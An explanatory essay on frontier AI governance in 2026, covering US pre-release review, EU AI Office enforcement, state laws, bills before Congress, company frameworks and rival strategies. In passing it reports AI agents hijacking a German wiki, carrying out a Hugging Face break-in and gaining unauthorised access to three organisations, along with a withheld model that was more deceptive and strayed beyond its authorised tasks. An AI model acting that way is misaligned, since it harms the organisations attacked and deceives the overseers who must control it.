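The US government uses a capability threshold. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which lets developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it could weaken America's lead.

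WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) interprets the order as leaving developers in control of when they release a model. That month, however, OpenAI restricted its next release at the administration's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that it had approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) quotes Sam Altman telling staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks reputational damage and national security scrutiny.

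The administration finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but did not publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it, according to a source in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra went through this review before its release in September. Altman called it a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). Brockman would not explain the steps to reporters (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026), but said the government had asked for no changes (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the review was. The threshold also covers only hacking, so a model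 that could automate AI research but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review.

### Europe's powers after release

The EU has much stronger powers, but they took effect later. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and require corrective measures. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code, if the documents are insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office can ultimately have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

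Constantin notes that the AI Office's evaluation powers begin only once a model is on the market. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic about its models' unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases. An unreleased model carried out most of the break-in, and if the Act does not cover such models, a developer could run its most dangerous system internally for months before the AI Office could evaluate it.

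Developers must also report serious incidents, but they can report only what they notice. When OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, outside researchers found out before OpenAI or the AI Office did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) adds that developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, so that regulators could compare companies without dictating the choices.

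### State laws and bills before Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, places its strictest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in immediate danger) and submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report such dangers. It is broader than the European evaluation powers in one important respect, because it covers internal use. But California cannot block a model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in every 11 minutes or less.

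New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. Both laws face federal opposition, and a December 2025 executive order set out to counter state regulation of AI. The order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them.

Congress has several proposals before it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Anthropic has circulated a milder draft. It would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its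 leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

These proposals differ most in who must prove what. Current tests often cannot show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, so whoever bears the burden of proof will often lose. Requiring proof of safety would therefore delay many harmless models, and requiring proof of imminent danger would let some harmful ones through. Any bill Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins.

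### Company frameworks

For now, developers make most release decisions under rules they wrote themselves. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks its models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released Astra, but it delayed the release, added safeguards, and gave customers versions that refuse the most dangerous requests.

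Later that month OpenAI did hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety, though the loss was fairly short-lived because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

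OpenAI had set the standard, run the tests and made the decision. Outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had evaluated the original Astra, but they had no power to stop its release. Aguilera Briones finds that Anthropic's policy is somewhat more open because it includes risk reports, a public record of changes and a stated aim of independent review, though Anthropic still certifies its own compliance. A company under pressure could lower its standard, and shelving a model does not necessarily end its internal use.

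### The United States, China and the United Nations

National rules cannot prevent a race between countries. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement.

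An incident channel could be valuable without a wider treaty. If an escaped American agent attacked a Chinese power company, a quick explanation might stop Chinese officials from mistaking an accident for an act of war. Limits on development would need much more, including agreed thresholds and some way for the two countries to inspect each other's data centres.

In 2025 an expert panel on AGI convened by the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents, recommended a global AGI observatory, a system for certifying safe AGI, a UN convention and a study of whether to create an international agency. The General Assembly itself took a smaller step in August 2025, when it set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. Both can spread knowledge to countries without their own AI laboratories, but neither can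 inspect developers, and neither covers military AI.

### Rival strategies

Behind the arguments over particular rules are different views of what governments should try to achieve.

**Prohibition.** In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. Their case is strongest if the first serious failure could be permanent, because nobody could then learn from it. The main difficulty is enforcement. If algorithms keep improving at the present rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 400 in five years, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites. A ban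 on superintelligence would also leave companies free to build AGI, which could then help them develop superintelligence.

**Licensing.** Governments already require approval for new medicines and aircraft, and a similar rule for AI would stop developers from judging their own work. Even OpenAI has called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release and independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. But AI safety has no equivalent yet to the clinical trials that drug regulators can rely on, so an AI regulator would have to refuse every licence or accept weak evidence. Expensive approval could also protect the largest companies from competition.

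**Deterrence.** Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state close to dominating others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Fear of sabotage would discourage every state from racing ahead. The great advantage of this approach is that it needs no treaty or trust, but rivals must be able to recognise a dangerous project, and AI progress has no equivalent of a nuclear test. If one suspicious project in 100 is a real bid for dominance, and spies correctly classify 90 per cent of both the real bids and the other projects, only one alarm in 12 would be real. Acting on a false alarm could start a war.

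**Resilience.** Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor making society better able to withstand misuse and accidents from any source. Hospitals would fix software flaws sooner, laboratories would screen orders for dangerous DNA, and regulators would collect better evidence of harm. These measures help even if forecasts of AGI are wrong, and they do not concentrate power in a few licensed companies. They work less well against harms that prevent recovery, such as a coup that leaves its leaders in control of the courts and the army.

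**Rapid development with light rules.** Trump's order promises not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Supporters of this approach argue that delay also leads to deaths if AI could speed up medicine, and that a country with the best models can defend itself against those of its rivals. Rules written too early may also fit the wrong technology. Compute thresholds, for example, work badly for test-time compute. The objection is that this approach relies on correcting mistakes after they happen, and nobody can recall a stolen model. The administration itself intervened in the June releases, which suggests that it does not entirely trust light rules either.

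### Where the rules fall short

Present rules deal mainly with single models and their release. They cover the problems that need early preparation very unevenly.

| Problem | What rules and frameworks do now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable behaviour | The EU can evaluate released models, and California receives summaries of internal risks | Compulsory outside tests before internal use |
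| Networks of agents | The EU regulates individual models that might belong to a network | Agent identities, shared records and someone responsible for the whole network |
| Misuse and theft | The US reviews hacking ability, and the EU requires good security for models with systemic risk | A binding US security standard that applies before a model gains dangerous abilities |
| Seizures of power | California protects some whistleblowers | Audits for secret loyalties and limits on who can command the strongest systems |
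| Loss of influence and income | Frontier AI rules do not address it | A secure public claim on AI's profits |

No single strategy would fill all these gaps. Licensing could cover internal use if developers needed approval before running a model on real tasks, but it would not help with a network of individually approved agents. Resilience would limit the damage from such a network without making anyone responsible for it. Under any of the five strategies, a country could use tax and property law to create a secure claim on AI's profits.

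Secret government review could add to the danger of a seizure of power. Under the American framework, officials in one branch of government may get the strongest models up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, on terms the public cannot read. Congress could reduce that risk without delaying any releases by requiring the administration to share the framework and the test results with a congressional committee and an independent inspector.
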